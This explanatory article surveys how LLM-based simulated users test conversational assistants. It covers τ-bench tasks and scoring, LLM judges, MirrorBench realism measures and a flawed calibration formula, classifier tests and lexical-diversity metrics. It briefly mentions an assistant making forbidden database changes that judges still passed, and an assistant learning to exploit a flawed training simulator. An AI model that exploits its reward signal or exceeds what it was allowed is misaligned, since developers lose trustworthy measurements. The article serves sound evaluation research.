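# Simulated users for testing conversational assistants: realism and diversity as separate criteria

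## Why are simulated users used to test assistants, and how does such a test run?

A user simulator, which some papers call a user proxy, is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation so that developers can test an assistant without a human user. The assistant may be a general chatbot, or a customer-service system that changes bookings and refunds orders through software tools. The simulator is now usually a large language model too. It receives a short description of what the user wants, called the user goal, and then replies to the assistant turn by turn. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as sampling the next user message $u_t$ from the probability distribution $P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$, where $C_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $\Psi$ is the background the developer supplies about the user.

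A fixed list of questions can test an assistant that answers one question at a time, but in a longer conversation each user message depends on the last reply, which is why the formula includes $C_{t-1}$. For example, a customer gives an order number or an email address depending on which the assistant asks for, and corrects the assistant if it has misunderstood. A script can follow only one of these paths, and the next version of the assistant may well take another. Even the same version may take another, since language models do not answer identically on every run. Stiefel discusses this difficulty with the dialogue researcher Zhou Yu in *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*. Developers can instead replay a recorded conversation up to some point and grade the next reply, but this does not test how the assistant copes with its own earlier mistakes.

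People can play the user's part in a test conversation, and they remain the reference, but they are slow and expensive. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 participants to run the 165 tasks of a single benchmark. A developer cannot do that every week to check whether each update has broken something that used to work (a regression test). Tests with people are also hard to repeat, because someone who has done a task once is no longer new to it, and a replacement brings different habits. Bernard and Balog (2024) note in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* that static test collections miss the interaction, and that studies with real users are hard to scale or reproduce.

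A simulator removes most of the cost of testing with people. To make a test repeatable, though, the experimenter has to keep the exact model checkpoint, because a later version of the same language model may behave differently (Balog and Zhai, 2023, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*).

### One test, from goal to score

The best-known tests of this kind come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants. It has an imaginary online shop with 115 tasks and an imaginary airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document that the assistant must follow.

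In one shop task, the user goal describes Yusuf Rossi, a customer who has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go. The benchmark also stores the correct outcome, which is a single exchange of both items for two particular replacements. The assistant never receives this outcome. Yao and colleagues wanted every goal to permit exactly one outcome, so they ran an assistant on each draft, read the transcript and tightened the wording until they found no ambiguity.

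The goal becomes the simulator's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. After that, the simulator receives only the messages between user and assistant, not the database, the tool calls or the shop's policy. The assistant has the policy and the tools but not the goal, which it has to get from the customer through conversation. The original simulator was GPT-4, sampled with some randomness, so the same goal produces different wording on each run.

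In the published run, the simulated user, Yusuf, and the assistant, GPT-4o, take turns. Yusuf opens by saying that he would like to make a couple of exchanges. The assistant asks for his email address. The simulator's goal doesn't include one, and Yusuf replies that he would rather not share it in chat but can confirm his name and postcode, which the shop's rules accept. When the assistant asks for the details of the exchanges, he describes only the keyboard. The assistant finds no clicky full-size model with RGB lighting and lists two others, one unlit and one with a white backlight. Yusuf picks the unlit one and confirms, and the assistant places the exchange.

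The thermostat comes up only after that. The shop allows one exchange per order, and the first exchange has already changed the order's status. The attempt at a second exchange returns an error, and the assistant transfers the case to a human.

Almost none of Yusuf's messages after the first could have been scripted in advance. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the assistant, which ignored a policy requirement to collect all the items before making the exchange. That seems fair, but the same assistant might well have exchanged both items, despite the same weakness, if the customer had named them together. The way a simulator phrases and orders its requests can therefore determine whether a test reveals a weakness in the assistant.

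When the simulator has finished its part, it writes a fixed stop marker and the conversation ends. If it never does, the conversation ends after 30 assistant actions. The complete conversation is called a rollout. Other designs separate the decision to stop from the writing of messages. One of the simulators in *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, first uses a separate prompt to decide whether to continue, and generates a message only if the answer is yes.

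**Scoring.** τ-bench multiplies two numbers, each 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored correct one. The second is 1 if the assistant's messages include all the information the task requires, such as a refund amount. Yusuf's run scores 0 because the database shows one exchanged item instead of two. The rule is objective and takes little effort to apply, but Yao and colleagues concede that it can pass a bad conversation. An assistant that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but may still score 1.

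Since a simulator can repeat a task as often as the developer likes, the test can also measure consistency. If an assistant succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

estimates the chance that $k$ runs all succeed, and the benchmark averages this over tasks. With six successes in eight runs the single-run rate is 75%, but the estimate for two successes out of two is 15/28, or about 54%. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run and fewer than 25% on eight runs out of eight. Each of those eight runs needs a customer with the same wishes and no memory of the earlier runs, which is more or less impossible to arrange with people. The simulated customer cost 23 cents per task, against 38 cents for the assistant.

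Many assistants work in settings with no stored correct answer, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares conversations, usually with written criteria and a rating scale. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 rollouts from the current version of the shop and airline tasks with both a judge and the database check. The judge gave the same verdict on repetition 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of rollouts. In 11 rollouts the assistant had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed at least ten of them. A judge's consistency therefore doesn't show that it is accurate, which matters here because LLM judges also score simulators for realism.

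### The benchmarks in use in 2026

τ-bench has gone through two large revisions. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, gave the simulated user some tools. In a new telecom domain the customer has a mock phone, and when the assistant suggests turning off airplane mode, the simulator calls a function that does it. What the customer then reports comes from the state of the phone, so the model has less room to invent. Barres and colleagues found errors in 16% of simulated telecom users' conversations, 6% of them critical to the test, compared with 40% and 12% in the older shop domain. (All four figures are shares of conversations.) These are lapses in playing the assigned part. A simulator could play the part without a single error and still sound like no customer who ever lived.

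Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. It adds banking tasks, from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), in which the bank's rules are spread across 698 documents. It also adds a voice version in which simulated callers interrupt the assistant and speak with street noise in the background. Sierra's announcement, *τ³-Bench*, lists fixes to older tasks, some of which had specified the wrong action as correct.

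The earlier revision is still in use alongside it. On November 20, 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page showed GPT-5.1 leading the airline tasks at 80%. OpenRouter routes requests to models at many providers, however, and uses the test to compare the providers, not the models' abilities. Newer benchmarks keep the basic arrangement. *T1-Bench* (2026) has a simulated customer with a predefined goal, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) scores 507 business workflows on the final state of the records. In the latter, Claude Opus 5 succeeds on 66.5% of single attempts and on 47.5% of tasks when all twenty attempts must succeed.

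The model that simulates the user tends to vary between published runs. The original simulator was GPT-4, while *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, ran τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.6 as the user. Two papers may therefore report scores on the same tasks but have tested their assistants with different simulated users.

### From agendas to language models

Simulated users are much older than today's language models. Bernard and Balog date them to information retrieval research in the 1970s, and their use with dialogue systems to a few decades later. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) cites an early statistical approach to dialogue simulation from 1997, in which Eckert and colleagues modelled a user's behaviour through probabilities. Such simulators could easily stop acting in line with the user's goal.

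The agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann and Young described in 2009 after earlier work with colleagues, keeps the user's goal fixed and turns it into a stack of things still to say. Handwritten rules update the stack after each turn. If the system asks for a travel date, the date moves to the top of the stack and is removed once the simulated user has given it. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this design as transparent, since anyone can see why the simulated user did what it did. But writing the rules takes work from someone who knows the domain, and *MUSE* (2026) notes that they transfer poorly to new domains. Neural simulators that learned from recorded dialogues saved some of that work, but they needed many recordings and their choices were harder to inspect.

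Language models removed both requirements. Given a paragraph of instructions, a general-purpose model can now play a customer of almost any service, in fluent prose. A model instructed to act as a user is called a prompted simulator. The instructions can be general or specific. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) includes both "a human user" and a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes among its personas.

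Most models available for prompting have been trained to be helpful assistants. Training starts with a base model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for answers that people or other models prefer. A prompted simulator is therefore usually an assistant model playing the role of a user. *MUSE* cites several studies arguing that such models differ fundamentally from human users and that prompting alone will not remove the difference. The alternative is a trained simulator, a model fine-tuned to write as users do. UserLM, for instance, was trained on the user turns in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

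### Driving, rating and training

The simulators described so far write the user's messages during a test. Developers also use simulators to rate the assistant afterwards, as a customer might in a satisfaction survey. Zhou and colleagues keep these roles separate, which makes sense because writing like a customer is a different ability from rating the assistant as strictly as a customer would.

Simulators can also help train assistants, either by generating many conversations for an assistant to imitate or by acting as the user in reinforcement learning, where the assistant tries things out and a reward strengthens whatever worked. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses a simulated user in this second way to train tool-using assistants. A flaw in the simulator is a bigger problem in training than in testing, because the assistant may learn to exploit it. Bernard and Balog therefore judge simulators for training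 by how closely they resemble real users' behaviour, and simulators for testing by how correctly they predict the assistant's performance with real users. They found that the simulator that did better on one objective did not always do better on the other.

### Two bad simulators

A simulator could take one real transcript of a customer changing a flight and replay that customer's messages in every test of that task. As long as the assistant's replies stay close to the original ones, each simulated conversation would have high realism, meaning that it closely matches what a real user would write in the same situation, because a real user wrote the messages. But the assistant could pass this test a thousand times and still fail a customer who writes in fragments or changes their mind halfway.

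Diversity means how much simulated wording or behaviour varies. A simulator that strings together random words from a large dictionary would produce enormously varied wording, both within one conversation and between users. But the assistant would presumably fail every conversation, and the developer would learn nothing about how it treats customers.

For testing, human-matched diversity, meaning variation close to that of real users, is a more useful target than as much variation as possible. The replayed transcript varies too little and the random words vary too much. Both simulators also do badly on coverage, the share of real users' kinds of behaviour that a simulator reproduces, because the transcript covers only one customer's behaviour and the random words cover almost nobody's.

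Nobody would use either of these, but simulators in use have milder versions of the same faults. Ni and colleagues say simulated users are often too polite and too similar to one another. Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *MIRRORBENCH* that simulators which LLM judges rated highly for realism could still fail to match real users' vocabulary patterns.

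## How is the realism of a simulated user measured?

Measuring realism requires comparing simulated conversations with some idea of how real users write. A language model can judge each conversation, drawing on the large amount of human writing in its training data. Alternatively, a developer can count features such as words, thank-yous and spelling mistakes in both real and simulated conversations, then compare the counts. The two methods often give different results for the same simulator.

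### Three questions for a judge

MirrorBench, a benchmark by Hathidara and colleagues, has three measures that rely on a judge. It starts with 795 real conversations from four public collections, two of general chatbot use and two in which a search system asks the user clarifying questions. A language model summarises each conversation as a user goal, including the user's tone and persona, and the simulator then plays that user. The assistant receives the real transcript as a guide, so the new conversation roughly follows the original. The judge (Claude 4 Sonnet in the main experiments) is told to rate only the user's messages and ignore the assistant's.

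GTEval measures similarity to one particular person. The judge reads the simulated conversation next to the real one from which the goal came, and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the simulated user matches the real one in style, tone and naturalness. If $c$ calls to the judge return the numbers $J_1$ to $J_c$, the score for conversation $j$ is their average, although by default there is only one call:

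$$\text{GTEval}_j = \frac{J_1 + J_2 + \cdots + J_c}{c}$$

GTEval originally had a different definition. *BotChat* (2023) introduced it as a comparison in which the judge is told that one of two conversations contains machine-written text and has to identify which one. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it in much the same way and reported how often the judge failed to identify the simulated conversation. MirrorBench cites *DialogueForge* for the measure but turns it into a similarity score, so GTEval numbers from the two papers are not comparable.

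Pairwise Indistinguishability doesn't ask about similarity. The judge receives the real and the simulated conversation in random order, labelled A and B, and picks the one whose user sounds more like a human, or declares a tie. The simulator's win rate over $c$ judgments, three by default, is

$$w_j = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{r=1}^{c}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\text{simulator chosen}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{tie}]\Big)$$

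where each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the event happened in that judgment and 0 if it did not. A win, a tie and a loss therefore average 0.5.

The target is 0.5, because a judge that cannot tell the two users apart should pick the simulator half the time. A simulator that wins much more or much less often than that has missed the target. One that wins too often must be doing more of something that the judge associates with human users than the actual human users did. Hathidara and colleagues define the measure this way, but they mark higher as better in the chart of their main results and count positive margins in a simulator's favour in their discussion.

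The choice of reading can reverse a comparison. On conversations from ChatbotArena, one of the general collections, GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.499 as a simulator and Claude 4 Sonnet had 0.652. Claude is better if a higher win rate is better, but GPT-4o is better if the distance from 0.5 is what counts, because it is only 0.001 away and Claude is 0.152 away. GTEval also scores GPT-4o higher, at 0.554 compared with 0.446 for Claude. *MIMESIS* (2026) runs a similar test from another benchmark, SimulatorArena, and correctly reports how far the judge's accuracy lies from 50% in either direction. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that rates on a scale from 1 to 7 which of two replies the real user wrote, and it incorrectly treats higher ratings as better without limit.

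Even a win rate of exactly 0.5 can be misleading. Because it is an average over conversations, a judge that could tell every pair apart would still produce it by always preferring the simulator in half of the conversations and never in the other half. A judge that guessed would also give every simulator this perfect score, which is a practical worry with small judges. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tested ten versions of a prompt for a nine-billion-parameter judge, and the best one identified the real conversation only 71% of the time.

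MirrorBench includes a check for whether the judge is guessing. In one experiment, Hathidara and colleagues gave the simulators no goal, only the instruction to act as a user. Claude's win rate fell from 0.652 to 0.022 on ChatbotArena and to zero on ClariQ, one of the search collections, which shows that the judge can detect a bad simulator.

The same experiment shows how the two paired measures differ. When the simulator received a topic of a few words instead of a full goal, Claude's win rate on ClariQ rose from 0.620 to 0.838, but its GTEval score fell from 0.213 to 0.189. In one ChatbotArena conversation, the real user had asked whether Joe was faster than Mark, given how each compared with Mary. With the full goal, GPT-4o asked much the same thing. With only the topic, it asked "Who is faster, Usain Bolt or a cheetah?", which a person might well ask but which was not this user's question.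 Hathidara and colleagues conclude that a simulator with only a topic sounds human but departs from what the user wanted. That is plausible, although the GTEval judge is told to ignore content. The short version also leaves out the description of the user's tone, which could explain such a small drop.

In Rubric-and-Reason, the judge sees only the simulated conversation, so no real one is needed. The judge answers yes or no to whether the user seems real, using a rubric with three criteria: concise language like a real user's, nothing scripted or artificial, and a realistic tone. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the score is the average of two answers.

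A measure without a reference takes little effort and works where no real conversations exist. But the judge then compares the simulator with its own idea of a user, and experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is a much easier test to pass. They had a judge read six-turn conversations and decide whether an AI had written the human's part. Llama 3.1 8B passed as human 73% of the time, but only 21% of the time when the judge also had a real conversation for comparison. Without a reference, GPT-4o passed slightly more often than real people did. Llama's pass rate on this test fell from 73% to 27% when the conversations ran to twelve turns, so a pass rate from short conversations is weak evidence of realism in long ones.

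### The controls, and a formula that breaks

Language models that act as judges may favour long messages, polite messages or their own writing. Hathidara and colleagues add two controls to expose such biases. In the human-human control, the judge compares a real conversation with an exact copy. In the proxy-proxy control, it does the same with a simulated conversation. Both controls should score close to 1 on GTEval and close to 0.5 on the pairwise measure.

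These controls seem unlikely to expose these biases. Two identical transcripts are equally long and equally polite, so a judge's preference for length cannot affect its choice. A judge that always picks the first conversation will also average about 0.5, because the order is random. For GTEval, the human-human control does provide a ceiling, but no second person could reach it, since two people with the same goal never write the same messages.

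Comparing two different people would be more informative. *Real or Robotic?* (2024), an early study of simulated chatbot users, came close to this. Nine language models tried to predict a user's next message in real conversations, and a human annotator attempted the same task as a baseline. If the annotator also fails to match the original user on some measure, a simulator's failure on that measure is only weak evidence that it is unrealistic.

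MirrorBench then uses the controls to rescale the pairwise score. With $\mu_{HH}$ and $\mu_{PP}$ for the average results of the human-human and proxy-proxy controls, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s_{\text{raw}} - \mu_{PP}}{\max(\epsilon,\ \mu_{HH} - \mu_{PP})},\ 0,\ 1\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

where "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The intended reading is that 0 means no better than the simulator's own baseline and 1 means indistinguishable from a human.

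The denominator is a problem because it is the difference between two controls that should both be near 0.5. The table below applies the formula to a few raw win rates, first with controls of 0.51 and 0.49 and then with both at exactly 0.50.

| Raw win rate | Calibrated, controls 0.51 and 0.49 | Calibrated, both controls 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.480 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
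| 0.501 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.652 | 1 | 1 |

With perfect controls, the score jumps from the worst possible to the best possible when a simulator moves from exactly on target to a thousandth above it. The same jump occurs whenever the human-human control falls below the proxy-proxy control, which should happen about half the time if both only fluctuate around 0.5. In either column, a simulator that the judge clearly prefers to real people also gets the best possible score. It would be better to report the raw win rate and its distance from 0.5.

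### How far can the judges be trusted?

Hathidara and colleagues had people score 50 to 100 conversations in each of four combinations of simulator and dataset, and compared those scores with Claude 4 Sonnet's. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.607 to 0.697 for GTEval and 0.532 to 0.671 for the pairwise measure.

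These correlations are moderate, but people don't agree perfectly with each other either. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) reports correlations of 0.546 and 0.586 between a judge and five annotators who counted inconsistent and uncooperative behaviour, about as high as the agreement among the annotators. By that standard, MirrorBench's judge does reasonably well. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.34 for the intentions behind everyday messages and 0.35 for their style, even after a good deal of work on the prompt. That test used just 50 samples, but a developer still probably shouldn't assume that a judge validated on one kind of conversation will do as well on another.

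Human judgments of realism are also noisy. For *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators read 64 transcripts, 16 of them from real users, and labelled each one as human or AI. They were right 51.6% of the time, and their agreement was no better than chance (Fleiss' κ of −0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *PersonaForge* takes this as evidence that its simulator is realistic, but annotators with no shared idea of what to look for would produce the same result with a mediocre simulator. The annotators also labelled a quarter of the real transcripts as AI.

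Annotators seem to spot simulated conversations better when they have experience with the simulator and know its quirks. *DIAL* (2025) therefore used a fixed panel of annotators from its own team. Even so, when the four simulators were ranked separately by each annotator's results, the agreement between the rankings was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W).

Realism scores also depend on the judge. Hathidara and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the simulator and changed only the judge. The GTEval score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 and was highest when GPT-4o was also the judge. The Rubric-and-Reason score ranged from about 0.79 to 0.98. GTEval scores varied much less when the whole test was repeated with the same judge, with a standard deviation of at most 0.016.

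A rank correlation cannot reveal this kind of difference between judges, since adding 0.3 to every score leaves the order unchanged. The difference is tolerable for GTEval as long as the same judge scores every simulator in a comparison. It is a bigger problem for the pairwise measure, where the target is a fixed win rate of 0.5. Whether GPT-4o passes for human on this measure depends on the judge. Its win rate was close to 0.5 or below it with Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, and clearly above 0.5 with GPT-4o or GPT-5.

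OpenAI's models may favour text from their own family, or they may be lenient towards every simulator. An experiment with only one simulator cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhu and colleagues tried Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as alternative judges and found no systematic bias in GPT-4o towards its own conversations. Hathidara and colleagues sensibly recommend using several judges, but averaging over judges will not remove a bias they all share.

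Asking the judge narrower questions appears to help. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), the judge scores only brevity, informality and how gradually a user gives out information, each from 1 to 5. To test this judge, the researchers had a strong language model write its own version of each of 998 real messages. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the model's versions 2.94.

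### Counting what users do

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* raises a more basic objection to judging conversations one at a time. A verdict of "unrealistic" doesn't show a developer what to fix, and some faults are invisible in a single conversation. A customer who thanks the assistant after every reply is realistic, but a thousand such customers in a row would be very odd. Finding this kind of fault requires counting how often real and simulated users do the same thing.

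*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups used an assistant to help plan a trip, a meal, a gift or how to learn a new skill. The simulated users had profiles listing their age, occupation, personality and habits, and the human participants described themselves under the same headings. The researchers compared the two groups on ten dimensions, mostly using labels assigned by GPT-4o.

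The simulated users wrote about 178 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message, and the people wrote 37. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, compared with 4.7% for the people, who were nearly always neutral in tone and hardly ever rude. The simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for the people, and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96%, compared with 14%. The people mostly gave no feedback and just typed the next request.

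The groups were alike in some respects. Both usually asked for a broad plan first and went into details later, except when choosing gifts, where more than half of the simulated users never got to the details. Wang and colleagues also count the usefulness of the assistant's suggestions as a similarity, though that depends at least as much on the assistant as on the user.

The simulated users talked only to GPT models, while the people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and received replies more than twice as long. Longer replies may well have led people to write shorter follow-ups, so the assistants could explain some of the difference in message length, but they can hardly explain the difference in politeness.

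Using a language model to label conversations again raises the problem of trusting a judge, but the problem is milder because a question such as whether a message is polite has a clearer answer than whether a user is real. Wang and colleagues labeled a sample by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's at least 89% of the time on every dimension and 99.5% of the time for politeness. High agreement is easy to get, though, when nearly every simulated conversation belongs in the same category.

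A count also needs some way to express the size of a difference. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* uses the total variation distance for categories. If $p_i$ is the share of real cases in category $i$ and $q_i$ the share of simulated ones, then

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This measure is 0 if the shares are identical and 100% if the two groups have no category in common. It is about 75% for Wang and colleagues' figures on feedback (none, positive, negative or both), so about three quarters of the simulated conversations would have to change category for the shares to match. For numerical features such as length, the framework uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the simulated values would have to shift to reproduce the real distribution.

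The framework's dataset has about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains. In each conversation, a user spent at least four turns on one task. Seven simulators attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The framework compares simulated users with real ones on eight dimensions: intentions, feedback, emotions, disclosures about themselves, apparent knowledge, message length, vocabulary and readability, and errors. In the selected results below, a "generic" simulator has only the persona of a human user, and an "informed" one has a persona written for the task.

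| | Words per conversation | Turns | Error rate | Feedback distance (%) | Self-disclosure distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 7.0 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 2,102 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted simulators write far too much, and a more detailed persona makes them write even more and talk more about themselves. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona is further from real users in its self-disclosure than any other simulator in the test. It seems to mention everything in its instructions, while real users mostly don't bring up their biographies with a chatbot.

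The table also shows that a simulator can match the average for real users without matching the distribution. GPT-4o-mini takes 7.0 turns on average, the same as real users, but its Wasserstein distance for turns is 0.91 because it has too many conversations of some lengths and too few of others. GPT-5.2 with the generic persona nearly matches the real error rate, but its distance on errors is 4.02, about twice that of UserLM, whose average error rate is further from the real one.

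UserLM has the smallest distance on most of these measures, but the experiment favored it in some ways. Part of the dataset comes from WildChat, which UserLM was trained on. The experiment also rejected any UserLM message outside a range of 3 to 25 words, as its developers recommend. Real users in this dataset averaged roughly 21 words per message, so many of their messages must have been longer than UserLM was allowed to write. UserLM doesn't adjust well to the subject either. Real users express more sadness when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM does not reproduce this difference.

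Commercial traffic shows a similar pattern. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared 4,000 real customer conversations with 1,000 simulated ones for the same assistants. The median length of the user's text was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. The study also included 226 real conversations on other topics, with a median of 20 words. MirrorBench lacks this kind of control, which shows how much two groups of real users can differ. Here, their median lengths were almost the same. A quarter of the simulated conversations had exactly eight user turns because the test allowed no more, while a quarter of the real customers left after one message.

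### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A developer who knows which features are used to measure realism can ask for them in the simulator's prompt. *AutoSim* (2026) points out that average message length and the share of polite messages are easy to measure in real conversations and easy to specify in a prompt. A simulator told to write 19-word messages and skip the thank-yous would score well on both features, even if it were unrealistic in other ways.

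A classifier two-sample test can detect differences that researchers did not think to count. Researchers mix equal numbers of real and simulated texts, train a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measure its accuracy on the rest. The target is again 0.5, and an accuracy well above that means the classifier has found a regular difference. *ConvApparel* (2026) trained such a classifier on shopping conversations and found a detectable gap for every simulator it tested.

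Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, applied the test to technical support at a telecommunications company. They trained six small language models, none much larger than a billion parameters, on nearly 88,000 chats between customers and human agents, and compared them with a prompted GPT-4o-mini. When the models wrote only the next customer message in a real conversation, the main classifier's accuracy was 0.636 for the best small model and 0.929 for GPT-4o-mini.

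On whole conversations, the classifier's accuracy was 0.977 for the best simulator, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and 1.0 for GPT-4o-mini. A conversation of twenty turns contains many more clues than a single message. Spelling and tone seem to be only a small part of these clues. When the researchers first translated everything into polite English, the accuracy of a simpler, word-counting classifier fell by only 0.02 on average.

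People had much more trouble telling simulated conversations from real ones. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations and cast 333 votes. Veyret and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. For realism, real conversations scored 1111 and Qwen's scored 1103, close enough that the order reversed in 41% of resamples of the votes. GPT-4o-mini came last with 845. The people and the classifier agree on which simulators are best and worst, but disagree on how realistic the best one is.

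The same study also used GPT-4o-mini as the LLM judge. The judge did not score realism, but it rated GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52. A developer relying only on that judge would have picked the simulator that people found least realistic. The volunteers also voted on coherence, and they put the real customers slightly ahead.

Veyret and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the classifier's near-perfect accuracy. Simulated conversations may be plausible individually but unrepresentative as a group, which a classifier can learn from thousands of examples but a volunteer cannot learn from two transcripts. The classifier may also be relying on something irrelevant. Not all the volunteers were experts in technical support, so some could have missed an absurd diagnosis.

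In the whole-conversation test, each model played both the customer and the support agent, and the classifier read both sides. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen as the agent while Qwen still played the customer, accuracy rose from 0.977 to 1.0, so some of what the classifier detects evidently comes from the simulated agent. Repeating the test on the customer's messages alone would show how much of the 0.977 is due to the simulated customer.

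## How is the diversity of simulated users measured?

Researchers use "diversity" for at least three properties of simulated users: how varied each user's vocabulary is, how differently users phrase the same request, and how much their behavior varies. If a developer simulates a thousand customers who all want to cancel a flight, for example, the third property depends on whether some of them lose patience, leave out the booking number or get the date wrong. A simulator can do well on any one of these properties and badly on the others, so a diversity score means little unless the reader knows which one it measures.

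### Varied words within one conversation

The measures for a single conversation come from linguistics. They distinguish tokens, which are all the words in a text counted with repeats, from types, which are the distinct words. If a customer's replies over a whole conversation are "yes yes no please no yes", the text has six tokens and three types, so its type-token ratio (TTR) is 3/6, or 0.5.

The TTR falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing common words. For MirrorBench, Hathidara and colleagues therefore chose three measures that try to correct for length. They apply these measures to all of a user's messages in a conversation, joined into one text.

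The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of $w$ tokens along the text, one token at a time, and averages the TTRs of all the windows. If the text has $N$ tokens and the $i$-th window contains $V_i$ types, then

$$\text{MATTR}_w = \frac{1}{N-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1}\frac{V_i}{w}$$

With a window of three, the example has four windows: "yes yes no", "yes no please", "no please no" and "please no yes". They contain 2, 3, 2 and 3 types, so MATTR is 10/12, or 0.833. MirrorBench uses a window of 50.

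Yule's K, which *Voice Under Revision* (2026) traces to work by Yule in 1944, measures repetition, so a lower value means a more varied text. If type $i$ occurs $f_i$ times, then

$$K = 10^4 \cdot \frac{\sum_i f_i^2 - N}{N^2}$$

In the example, "yes" occurs three times, "no" twice and "please" once. The squares of these counts add up to 14, so K is 10,000 × (14 − 6)/36, or 2222. K divided by 10,000 is the chance that two words drawn at random from the text, with the first put back before the second draw, are separate occurrences of the same word.

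HD-D, short for hypergeometric distribution diversity, is the average TTR of all the samples of $s$ tokens that one could draw from the text without putting any back:

$$\text{HD-D}_s = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i\left(1 - \binom{N-f_i}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the chance that type $i$ appears in the sample at least once. With samples of two, this chance is 0.8 for "yes", 0.6 for "no" and 0.333 for "please". Their sum, 1.733, divided by the sample size of 2 gives an HD-D of 0.867. MirrorBench uses samples of 42.

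We can see how length affects these measures by deleting three of the six words, keeping the rest in order, and averaging the scores over all possible deletions.

| Measure | All six words | Average with three words left |
|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| MATTR, window of 3 | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| Yule's K | 2222 | 1778 |
| HD-D, samples of 2 | 0.867 | 0.867 |

TTR rises steeply as the text gets shorter. K falls, although this effect fades in texts of more than a few dozen words. HD-D stays the same because it averages over samples of a fixed size. MATTR changes because deleting words puts different words next to each other.

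In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen (2024) ran tests of this kind on 411 essays by learners of English. HD-D was by far the most stable measure. MATTR scores showed no overall drift, but some essays changed rank when they were shortened. In *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, however, Kyle, Eguchi and colleagues found HD-D unreliable across lengths in learners' speech and supported an optimised version of MATTR.

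Bestgen blames results like this mainly on a common test that compares a text with its own consecutive pieces. The objection seems fair, because an essay whose conclusion repeats its introduction is repetitive, but neither half contains the repetition on its own.

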